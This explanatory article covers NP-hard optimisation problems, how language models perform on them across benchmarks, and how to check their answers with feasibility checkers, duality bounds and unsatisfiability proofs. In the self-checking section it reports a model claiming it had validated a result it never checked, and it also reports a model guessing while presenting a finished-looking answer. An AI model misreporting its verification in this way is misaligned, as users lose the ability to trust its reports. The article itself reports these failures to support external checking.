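# AI-designed solutions to NP-hard problems: how far to trust them and how to check them

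## What NP-hard means and what can be claimed about a solution

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem both quickly and exactly on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many everyday planning problems are NP-hard, such as routing delivery vans, drawing up exam timetables and assigning crews to flights. So is deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Companies have used specialised software and rules of thumb for such problems for decades. People now also give them to AI models, whose answers range from one van's route to a theorem about all possible inputs. How far to trust an answer, and how to check it, depends on what someone claims about it. The terms for stating such claims come from complexity theory,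 the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a general task, and an instance is one specific input to it. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest tour through any given list of cities. One instance is the sixty stops on a van's Tuesday round, with the driving times between them. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives a right answer on every instance, so a perfect route for Tuesday does not show that the same method will find one for Wednesday.

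Theorists measure an algorithm's speed by how its number of steps grows with the length of the input. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official problem description for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, defines the worst-case running time T(n) as the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of length n. In theory, an algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that there is a fixed k for which T(n) never exceeds n^k + k. This convention is rough. As Cook remarks, nobody could run a program that needs n^100 steps, even at n = 10, and some algorithms with a modest exponent have constant factors so large that they are useless too. But it separates most usable methods from brute force. Trying every combination of true and false for 60 variables takes about 10^18 trials, or 36 years at a billion trials a second, and each further variable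 doubles the time.

Many of the problems that matter in practice are optimisation problems, where the task is to find the best solution by some measure. One of them will serve as a running example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and the minimum vertex cover problem is to find a cover with as few vertices as possible. One can picture the edges as corridors and the vertices as junctions, with a guard at a junction able to watch every corridor that ends there. The example graph has seven vertices and six edges. A centre c has edges to a1, a2 and a3, and each of these has one more edge, to its own outer vertex b1, b2 or b3:

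```
b1 --- a1 --- c --- a2 --- b2
              |
              a3
              |
              b3
```

Complexity theory mostly deals with decision problems, which have a yes or no answer. The decision version of vertex cover is to determine whether a given graph has a cover of at most k vertices. A fast algorithm for this version would also give a fast way to find a minimum cover. Trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the minimum size. The cover itself can then be found by going through the vertices one at a time, deleting each one and checking whether the rest of the graph has a cover with one vertex fewer. If it does, the deleted vertex goes into the cover. If not, it goes back into the graph. Cook describes the same trick for logical formulas, fixing one variable at a time to whichever value keeps the formula satisfiable.

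### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate, which is extra data that lets a program confirm the answer in polynomial time without repeating the search. In Cook's formal version, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking relation R and a fixed k such that the answer for an input w is yes exactly when R(w, y) is true for some string y of length at most |w|^k. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself doesn't need the certificate.

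The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true/false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each joining at most three variables or their negations by "or". Cook gives this instance:

(P or Q or R) and (not P or Q or not R) and (P or not Q or S) and (not P or not R or not S)

The answer is yes, and a certificate is the assignment that makes P and Q true and R and S false. A reader can confirm it by finding a true item in each of the four brackets.

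These problems are connected by reductions, polynomial-time translations that turn each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. This problem can be reduced to vertex cover by making a new graph in which an edge joins two users whenever they are *not* friends. Three hundred users are all mutual friends exactly when every edge of the new graph has at least one end among the remaining users, which makes those remaining users a vertex cover. A fast algorithm for vertex cover would therefore also find groups of friends.

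A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Cook proved in 1971 that NP-complete problems exist by showing that satisfiability is one. He wrote the whole run of any polynomial-time checker as a logical formula, with variables standing for the unknown certificate, so that some assignment satisfies the formula exactly when some certificate passes the check. A year later Richard Karp used this result to show that 20 other problems are NP-complete, and Leonid Levin reached similar results independently. Fortnow now puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP, and P would equal NP. The decision version of vertex cover is NP-complete. The minimisation version is NP-hard but not in NP, because its answer is a set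 of vertices rather than a yes or no.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Because T(n) is a maximum, an algorithm that finishes at once on almost every input but takes very long on a few rare ones still counts as slow. Hardness is not defined for a single instance, since for any one input a trivial program can print the stored answer. Restricting the inputs can also remove the difficulty. For example, on trees, which are connected graphs without cycles, a simple algorithm finds a minimum vertex cover quickly, however large the tree. Real timetables and circuit designs also have structure, and established solvers (software that searches for optimal solutions to a formally stated problem and can often prove optimality) exploit it on inputs with far more variables than brute force could handle. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm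 that works on "most" inputs.

Even when a problem is NP-hard, an exact answer to a particular instance may be within reach. But solving a thousand instances doesn't show that a method can solve every instance efficiently. Those thousand may all be easy, and success on easy instances is compatible with everything theorists believe about hard ones. This mistake is more tempting when an AI model has done the work.

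### Finding and checking

All checking relies on a solution being easier to check than to find. As Basu and Sabin (2026) observe in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, filling in a Sudoku grid can be painstaking, but checking a completed one takes seconds. To check a proposed tour, a program confirms that it visits every city once and adds up the distances. To check a proposed vertex cover, it confirms that every edge has at least one end in the set. The check is the same whether the proposal came from an unreliable model, a solver or a lucky guess, and once the proposal passes, its source no longer matters.

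When a model reports the opposite, that *no* assignment satisfies a formula, its claim is much harder to support. Checking all 2^n assignments would confirm it, but that repeats the brute-force search. A short proof sometimes exists, for example when two of the conditions contradict each other, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most researchers doubt that there is one. If every "no" to an NP-complete problem had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Cook notes that the conjecture NP ≠ coNP, which is still unproved, is equivalent to the statement that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies, the formulas that are true under every assignment.

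Some problems in NP have short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. One example is deciding whether a number b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. The certificate for "yes" is such a divisor. The certificate for "no" is the complete prime factorisation of b, which shows that its smallest prime factor is at least a. Negative claims about NP-complete problems can also be proved, but nobody has found a type of certificate that keeps the proof short on every instance.

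Claims of optimality are hard to check for the same reason. A few dozen additions are enough to confirm that a tour takes 410 minutes. Confirming that it is the shortest tour also requires showing that no tour takes less than 410 minutes, which is a "no" answer to a decision problem. Likewise, any cover with k vertices proves that the minimum is at most k, but proving that the minimum is exactly k also requires showing that k − 1 vertices are not enough. Solvers can often supply such a proof for a particular instance, as a certificate of optimality, but there is no general guarantee that it will be short. When a model returns a schedule labelled as the best possible, confirming that label therefore takes more evidence than confirming that the schedule is valid.

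### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. Each proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Roughly, the theorem is that additions and multiplications alone cannot compute the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) in a polynomial number of steps. It does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that they may be much more powerful.

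Specialists disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whereas Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt one was "not far". OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow 3-SAT must be, but this has not brought a proof that P = NP much closer. The running time that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give for the new algorithms in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* is still far above any polynomial. Whether P equals NP may matter less than expected to someone with vans to route, because an algorithm that proved P = NP could be too slow to use, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not change how well today's solvers work.

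### What a model can deliver

"The AI solved it" can mean four different things. The simplest is that the AI produced an answer to one instance, such as a tour, a timetable or a set of vertices. Whoever presents the answer claims at least that it is feasible, meaning that it satisfies all the constraints, and may also claim that it is optimal. Neither claim applies to any other instance.

A model may instead restate the task as variables, constraints and a quantity to minimise, and leave the search to a solver. The main claim is then that this formulation is faithful, meaning that its solutions correspond to those of the real task and give the same value for the quantity being minimised. If the model leaves out the rule that drivers need a break, the solver may return a plan that is provably optimal for the formulation but gives drivers no break.

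The model may instead write a program to run on instances that nobody has seen yet. Most such programs are heuristics, algorithms that often find good solutions but don't guarantee them. The usual claim, based on tests, is that they find better solutions than some existing method, or find good ones sooner, on instances of a certain kind and on a certain machine.

Finally, a model may prove a theorem about an algorithm, for instance that its running time never exceeds some function of n. Such a claim covers every instance, including ones too large for any computer to store, and it can be true of an algorithm that nobody has ever run.

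The claims themselves differ in how much they cover, and so in what it would take to overturn them.

| Claim | What it covers | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | One solution to one instance | A single violated constraint |
| Optimal | All solutions to one instance | A better feasible solution |
| Within a factor r of the optimum | Every instance | One instance where the result is worse than r times the optimum |
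| Fast in practice | The kind of instance the user has, on real machines | Slow runs on typical instances of that kind |
| Fast in the worst case | Every instance of every size | A family of inputs on which the time outgrows every polynomial |

The third row describes an approximation algorithm, a fast algorithm proved to stay within a stated factor of the optimum on every instance. The proof does not require knowing the optimum. For vertex cover, one such algorithm picks any edge that the cover does not yet touch, adds both of its ends to the cover, and repeats until no such edge remains. The picked edges share no ends, and every possible cover must contain at least one end of each, so the resulting cover is at most twice the minimum size.

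It was long uncertain whether a fast algorithm for vertex cover could guarantee a factor smaller than 2 by some fixed margin. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) could cite only assumptions against it, including the unique games conjecture, which he said nobody could be completely confident was true. OpenAI proved that conjecture in a batch of results listed in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), so such a guarantee is now known to be impossible unless P = NP. A proof that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 1.9 would therefore also prove that P = NP, and if a model offers one, it is far more likely to contain a mistake. A heuristic that comes within one per cent of the minimum on every road network its users have tried is believable, as long as nobody presents that figure as a guarantee.

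## Asking a model for the answer directly

The simplest way to use a language model on an NP-hard problem is to describe the instance and ask for the solution. The model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Reasoning models first write out long chains of reasoning, in which they can try candidates and reject them. A solver records the possibilities it has ruled out, but a model working without code can only track them in the text it has written so far. It may skip large parts of the search without the answer showing it.

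The seven-vertex graph from the previous section shows two ways such answers can go wrong. Its minimum vertex cover is {a1, a2, a3}. The answer {c, a1, a2} breaks a constraint because it leaves the edge between a3 and b3 uncovered. The answer {c, a1, a2, a3} is feasible but one vertex too large, and a greedy rule that starts with the vertex with the most edges can produce it. A model may also run out of tokens before it answers, or stop working through the problem and guess.

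### Scores by size of instance

NLCO (Natural Language Combinatorial Optimization) is a benchmark of 43 optimisation problems that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*. They took most instances from established libraries, cut them down to a size that a model can read, and turned each into an everyday story about, say, parcel rounds or school buses. The model sees only the text and may not write code or call a solver. A program tests whether its answer is feasible and then compares the value with a solver's optimal or near-optimal solution. There are 50 instances of each problem at each of three sizes, 6,450 in all. The models date from 2025, and these are some of their scores:

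| Model | Small: feasible | Small: optimal | Large: feasible | Large: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 98.7% | 88.2% | 92.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (without reasoning) | 70.4% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 7.8% |

For vertex cover, a "small" instance has 8 to 12 vertices and a "large" one has 19 to 25. Even a set of 25 vertices has only about 34 million subsets, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

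Nearly all of the leading models' answers remained feasible as instances grew, but far fewer were optimal. GPT-5.1's feasible answers differed from the reference value by about 0.6% on average on small instances and about 19% on large ones (converted from the logarithmic average in the results), although it wrote about 16,600 tokens per large instance, compared with 6,600 per small one. Across the models, the share of feasible answers rose quickly as the token limit increased and then levelled off, while the share of optimal answers rose more slowly and stopped rising at a much lower level.

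Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used larger instances in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC), a benchmark that can generate instances of 25 NP-complete problems at any difficulty. Every instance has a solution, and the model must write one out, since a bare "yes" could be a guess. They tested models from early 2025 on 12 of the problems, at ten difficulty levels with 90 instances each. On 3-SAT, most of the larger models solved more than 80% of instances at level 1 and almost none at level 10. DeepSeek-R1 declined most slowly but still solved 15% or less at level 10. These final scores are weak evidence of the models' limits, because the team had set the difficulty levels so that success would exceed 90% at level 1 and fall below 10% at level 10.

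As instances got harder, the stronger models wrote more tokens up to a point and then fewer, which suggests that they were giving up the search. In one failed attempt to find a short string containing a list of required substrings, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its candidate might lack some of them, then added, "So I'll have to take a guess." Such a guess produces a wrong answer that looks finished. The smaller QwQ-32B often reached a limit of 7,500 tokens before it finished working, a failure that depends partly on the tester's settings.

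Feasibility can also be very easy to achieve. *NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers ten NP-hard tasks, each with an instance generator, a program that verifies answers and a heuristic that supplies a reference solution. Its benchmark reports the share of feasible answers and the average quality relative to the heuristic, counting infeasible answers as zero. In October 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 91.5% for feasibility and 76.9% for quality. One task was to split a graph into two equal halves while cutting as little edge weight as possible. Any equal split is feasible, and all of o3's were, but their quality was only 51.4%. They cut roughly twice as much edge weight as the heuristic's splits, which may themselves fall short of the optimum.

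### Results from 2026

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li et al., May 2026) contains 39 types of decision problem, including vertex cover, scheduling and placing queens on a chessboard. A model must either produce a valid solution or state correctly that none exists. Without tools, GPT-5.5 got 66.9% of the hard set's 329 instances right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 42.6%. These scores are lower than the models would get on randomly chosen instances, because the set includes only instances that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set of 266 instances, the same three models scored between 84.2% and 87.6%. Letting GPT-5.5 run Python with general-purpose solvers raised its score on the hard set to 80.9%.

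Some evidence suggests that accuracy now falls less steeply with problem size, though it comes from the related task of writing proofs in logic. Every model in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) did worse on longer problems. Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped below 40% on the longest.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* reports newer scores, from October 2026, on NP-complete problems paired with counterparts solvable in polynomial time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4% on the polynomial-time problems and 68.4% on the NP-complete ones. The benchmark imposed time limits, so it was probably scoring programs rather than answers the model wrote out itself. Exact percentages for direct answering will soon be out of date. The drop in success rate on larger instances has been more lasting, so a user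 whose instance is larger than those tested should expect a lower success rate than the published figure.

### Where answers break most often

Difficulty depends on the type of answer required as well as the size of the problem. In NLCO, GPT-5.1 found the optimum in 94% of problems that ask for a choice of sets, such as covering a region with as few service areas as possible, 75% of those where the answer consists of numbers or yes/no labels, and 58% of those where it is a tour, path or tree. A tour can fail as a whole even if each step looks sensible, for example by leaving a distant city stranded.

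Models break timing constraints most often. In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues pooled the infeasible answers of all their models and found that 31.7% had failed on what they call temporal consistency: jobs that overlap on one machine, start before an earlier step has finished, or miss a delivery window. They classify nine of the 43 problems as involving this pattern, so about a fifth of the problems produced almost a third of the failures. In another 12.6% of the infeasible cases, the model had not finished within its token limit.

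Models also did badly when the objective depended on the worst part of the solution, such as the finishing time of the last job. GPT-5.1 found the optimum in 56% of these cases, compared with 77% when the objective was a plain sum. Jiang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a single local error does more damage under such an objective. But six of the eight problems with this kind of objective also involve temporal consistency, so the benchmark cannot really show which of the two features causes the difficulty. Either way, a job-shop schedule (an order of work for jobs that share several machines) deserves more suspicion than a choice of sets of similar size.

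### The same problem in different words

Textbook problems such as graph colouring appear all over the internet, often with worked solutions, so a model might do well on them by recalling a familiar pattern. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) tested this in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* with the EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems) dataset, which presents each instance in several versions that have the same optimal solution.

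In graph colouring, the task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, using as few colours as possible. One everyday version asks a teacher to divide students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. The inverted version changes the rule so that vertices *without* an edge between them must differ. To keep the answer the same, the team also swapped the graph for its complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. They treated the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) and the travelling salesman problem in a similar way. The random instances were small, with 4 to 9 vertices or cities, or up to 24 items. The table gives the share that each model solved optimally, with the everyday figure averaged over three stories:

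| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 55.3% | 0.7% |
| Graph colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 38.0% |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 62.4% | 67.3% |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o | 37.3% | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| Travelling salesman | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 22.7% | 28.0% |

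GPT-4o had a worked example in its prompt and DeepSeek-R1 did not, so the fair comparison is along each row. A method that worked only on the underlying mathematics would score the same in every version. The drops therefore show that performance depended on the presentation, but not that the models were merely reciting. The inverted colouring problem has the same answer as the original but takes more work, because the prompt lists the edges and the model has to reason about the pairs that are not listed. The everyday versions are a cleaner test because they keep the original rules. On these, DeepSeek-R1 lost under three points on colouring and knapsack, but twelve on the travelling salesman.

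Some simpler explanations fit the evidence poorly. Only 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems were right for the textbook rule, whereas many would have been if the model had just overlooked the word "non-adjacent" and its equivalents. Most of the gaps remained when the prompt named the textbook problem. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the underlying problem in about 70% of its workings anyway, so it often recognised the problem and still failed to solve it.

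A greedy rule solved 98.0% of the textbook colouring instances, far more than GPT-4o. Duchnowski and colleagues then built a harder set of only instances that the greedy rule fails to solve, and GPT-4o's score on colouring dropped from 60.0% to 25.0%. This suggests that much of GPT-4o's success had come from instances where taking the obvious next step works.

Newer models do better on disguised problems, at least on small instances. Every NLCO problem is written as an everyday story, and the best models of late 2025 still found the optimum in about nine out of ten small instances. But NLCO has no textbook versions of the same instances, so it doesn't measure how much the wording still hurts performance, and it doesn't test inverted rules. A user can run a small version of the experiment by giving a model the same instance twice in different words. If both answers are feasible but their values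 differ, the worse one is not optimal, though answers that agree may still both be wrong.

### Self-checking and stated confidence

A program can easily check a proposed solution, but a model may make mistakes when it checks its own. A large vertex cover instance in NLCO has about 43 edges, and the model has to look up every one correctly. If it gets each lookup right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole check correctly only about 65% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same model does the review and starts from the same text. If it dropped an edge while copying the graph, it will probably not notice that the edge is missing when it reviews the cover.

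In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers to graph colouring problems. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at finding them, and criticising and revising its own answers did not help. An external checker did help, mainly because it could identify a correct colouring when one turned up among repeated attempts. The content of the criticism made little difference. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati got similar results in 2024 when they added arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks.

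Reasoning models check their work far more, but this does not always help. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 failed attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 had answered directly. In 93 of them the model ran out of tokens before settling on an answer, and it tended to check every intermediate conclusion two or three times. In NPPC, Yang and colleagues found failures in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet sketched a method, skipped the detailed calculation and then wrote that it had validated the result when it had not.

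Pati and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between verdict and solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run without extended thinking, was right about whether a solution existed in 72.0% of instances but gave a fully correct answer in only 18.5%. It often said a solution existed and then gave an invalid one, and it identified 17 of the 101 instances that had no solution. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 79.0% of instances and a fully correct answer in 66.9%, so the gap does seem to be narrowing with stronger models.

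Self-checking is still useful while a model is solving a problem. The NLCO results suggest that extra tokens help models satisfy constraints up to a point, partly through self-checking. But if self-checking raises the share of feasible answers from 80% to 95%, and every answer comes with the same assurance, the user cannot tell which 5% are infeasible. A short program that tests every constraint can identify them. A model's claim that its answer is optimal is even less reliable, because rereading a tour cannot show that no shorter one exists.

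### Training on problems with checkable answers

Because programs can score answers to these problems, researchers can also train models on them. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), Jiang, Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate solvers on seven NP-hard problems, using 500,000 solved instances of each. The prompts included hints, such as each city's two nearest neighbours.

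After learning by imitation, the model wrote solutions that looked good but often slightly exceeded the limits. In a sample of infeasible delivery routes, the vans were overloaded by about 5% on average. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward solutions that satisfied the constraints and came close to the reference, and the share of feasible delivery plans rose from 59% to 80%. Finally, they sampled eight answers per instance and kept the best feasible one, which brought feasibility to 100% and the average gap to 4.5%. This last step needs a program outside the model to check which of the eight are feasible.

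Li and colleagues trained a version of the same small model on their ten tasks using only reinforcement learning. Feasibility rose from 29.6% to 93.1%, higher than for any other model they tested, including o3. Quality rose only from 14.6% to 46.6%, well short of o3's 76.9%. On the route-planning tasks, the trained model gave feasible answers 98.2% of the time, but at 28.9% of the reference quality. The reward may partly explain why quality lagged behind feasibility. An infeasible answer lost 1.5 points, while a feasible one earned between 0 and 1 depending on its quality, so the model gained more from making an answer feasible than it could from improving one that already was.

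It is less clear how far the training transfers. Li and colleagues report gains on outside tests of logic, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, and larger gains when the training tasks were more varied. This suggests some general benefit, but the tests do not measure whether the model can solve an NP-hard problem it was not trained on. Jiang, Wu and colleagues found that a single model could learn all seven of their problems, and that their routing models could handle cities laid out differently from those in training. Larger instances remained difficult. On job-shop scheduling, the gap to the reference grew from 2.9% for instances with 5 to 10 jobs to 16.3% for those with 15 to 20.

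## Checking one answer: constraints, bounds and certificates

When a model returns a tour, a timetable or a vertex cover, the easiest check is whether the answer satisfies the constraints. Showing that no other solution is much better takes more work, and showing that none is better at all often takes far more.

### Feasibility checkers

A feasibility checker is a short program that reads the instance and the proposed solution, tests every constraint and calculates the value of the objective. For vertex cover, a few lines of Python are enough:

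```
def check(vertices, edges, cover):
    if len(set(cover)) != len(cover) or not set(cover) <= set(vertices):
        return "malformed answer"
    for u, v in edges:
        if u not in cover and v not in cover:
            return f"edge {u}-{v} is uncovered"
    return f"feasible, size {len(cover)}"
```

On the example graph, the program rejects {c, a1, a2} and reports the uncovered edge. Given {a1, a2, a3}, it reports a feasible cover of size 3. The first test checks for repeated vertices and vertices that aren't in the graph, because a model may output either. The program counts the vertices itself because a model can produce a valid solution and still give the wrong total.

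The user should write the checker from the original problem statement and have it read the original data, not the model's copy. If a model gets a rule about drivers' hours wrong and also writes the checker, the checker will probably accept the faulty plan. Having a second model write the checker reduces this risk, but related models may make the same mistake. A checker that follows the problem statement will not catch errors in it.

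The checker also needs testing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large set of checking programs that AI agents wrote and no human reviewed. When 18 errors were planted in one of the programs that read input files, the agents' original tests missed 15, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A user can run a similar test on a small scale by taking a valid solution, breaking one constraint at a time by the smallest possible amount, and confirming that the checker rejects each altered solution.

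When quantities are fractional, the checker must decide how much rounding error to allow. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 digits, and they accept solutions that violate a constraint by no more than a tiny tolerance. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a widely used open-source solver, a solution found this way is unlikely to satisfy every constraint exactly. Overloading a van by a hundredth of a gram doesn't matter, but an equally small error could invalidate a mathematical proof, so the checker should report the tolerance it used.

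### Lower bounds and duality

A feasible solution shows that the optimum is at least as good as its value. Proving that the optimum is no better requires a lower bound, or an upper bound for a maximisation problem. In the example graph, no two of the edges a1–b1, a2–b2 and a3–b3 share a vertex. Every cover must contain at least one end of each edge, so it has at least three vertices. The cover {a1, a2, a3} has exactly three and is therefore optimal. The three edges are a complete certificate of optimality, which a reader can check in a few seconds.

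The number of disjoint edges is a lower bound on the size of a vertex cover, but it can be less than the true minimum. In a triangle, any two edges share a vertex, so the bound is one even though the smallest cover has two vertices.

Linear programming gives a stronger bound. Let x_v be 1 if vertex v is in the cover and 0 if it isn't. The problem is then:

```
minimise    the sum of all x_v
subject to  x_u + x_v ≥ 1   for every edge uv
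            x_v is 0 or 1   for every vertex v
```

The linear relaxation of this problem lets each x_v take any value between 0 and 1. It is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. Every cover is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is at most the size of the smallest cover. In the triangle, the minimum is 1.5, reached by setting all three variables to ½. A cover has a whole number of vertices, so any cover of the triangle needs at least two.

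A reader can use duality to check such a bound without solving the linear program again, given a suitable weight for each edge. The weights must be at least 0, and the weights of the edges meeting at any one vertex must add up to no more than 1. Adding up these weights at each vertex of a cover counts every edge at least once, because the cover touches every edge. Each vertex contributes at most 1, so any cover must have at least as many vertices as the total weight of all the edges. Finding the weights with the largest total is another linear program, called the dual, and the duality theorem guarantees that this total equals the relaxation's minimum. A weight of ½ on each edge of the triangle proves the bound of 1.5. Disjoint edges are the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

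On some graphs even the best weights fall well short:

| Graph | Bound from disjoint edges | Bound from linear programming | Smallest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-vertex example | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1.5, so 2 | 2 |
| Four mutually joined vertices | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 mutually joined vertices | 50 | 50 | 99 |

When every pair of vertices is joined by an edge, a cover can leave out only one vertex, since leaving out two would leave the edge between them uncovered. In the relaxation, vertices can be counted fractionally, so half of each vertex is enough to cover every edge.

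Rounding can also invalidate a bound. A weight of ⅓ on each of the six edges between four mutually joined vertices proves a bound of 2. If a solver prints the weights as 0.3334, they add up to 1.0002 at each vertex, which exceeds the limit of 1, so they no longer prove a bound. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) therefore treats the multipliers from a floating-point solver as candidates until a checker has confirmed them in exact fractions. On one instance the check failed because a set of constraints that was supposed to be contradictory had an exact solution.

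### The optimality gap and branch and bound

The optimality gap is the difference between the value of the best solution found and the best proved bound. For four vertices p, q, r and s, each joined to the other three, the cover {p, q, r} has size 3 and the linear programming bound is 2, so the gap is 1, or 33% of the value found. Some software divides by the bound instead, which gives 50%, so it is safer to report the value and the bound along with the percentage. The cover in this example is optimal, and the gap is large only because the bound is weak.

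Solvers usually close the gap by branch and bound. They split the problem into cases and calculate a separate bound for each. Here, two cases are enough:

- If p is not in the cover, then q, r and s must all be in it, because each has an edge to p. The cover has at least 3 vertices.
- If p is in the cover, the triangle formed by q, r and s still needs covering. Its bound is 1.5, which makes 2.5 in total and 3 after rounding up.

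Every cover falls under one of these cases, so the minimum is 3 and the gap is zero. On a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting and discards a case once its bound is no better than the best solution found so far. The overall bound is the lowest bound among the cases still open, and it rises as the solver works through them. Solvers also add constraints, called cuts, that rule out fractional solutions without ruling out any whole-number ones.

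The drawback is that the proof now consists of the whole tree of cases, which may have millions of branches. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) points out that a linear program always has a short certificate of optimality, but a problem with whole-number variables may not.

Solvers also have bugs. Philipp reports that clasp, an established solver for logic programs, returned a wrong optimum in its default configuration on one unusual type of rule, and that its maintainers fixed the error within days. A user who needs more than the solver's answer can ask for a log of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

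An AI model's answer is still useful here. If the model has found a cover of size k, the solver only has to prove that no cover of size k − 1 exists. The solver produces the certificate, so nobody has to trust the model.

### DRAT and LRAT: proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable

A logical formula can express whether a cover of size k − 1 exists. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a cover of size k is optimal. The same method works for checking a model's answer that a timetable is impossible.

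A modern SAT solver (a solver for logical formulas) tries out values, runs into contradictions, and records what it learns from each as a new clause, meaning a condition joined by "or". A DRAT proof is essentially the list of these learned clauses in order. It ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Philipp illustrates the checking with four clauses that cannot all hold:

```
1.  x or y
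2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
5.  x                 because of 1, 2
6.  (empty clause)    because of 5, 3, 4
```

To check line 5, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. For line 6, clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and this makes clause 4 false.

DRAT files don't name the clauses that produce each contradiction, so the checker has to search for them. LRAT files list these clauses in order, so the checker only has to look them up. This makes an LRAT checker faster and also small enough for people to prove it correct. Both formats let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs. They also allow some steps that don't follow logically from the earlier clauses but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

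The annual SAT Competition has made such proofs routine. Solvers in its main track must print an assignment for every formula they report satisfiable and write a proof for every formula they report unsatisfiable. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong assignment or incorrect proof disqualifies a solver. In 2025, solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and proof checkers had 45,000. A formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that checking usually takes about as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT.

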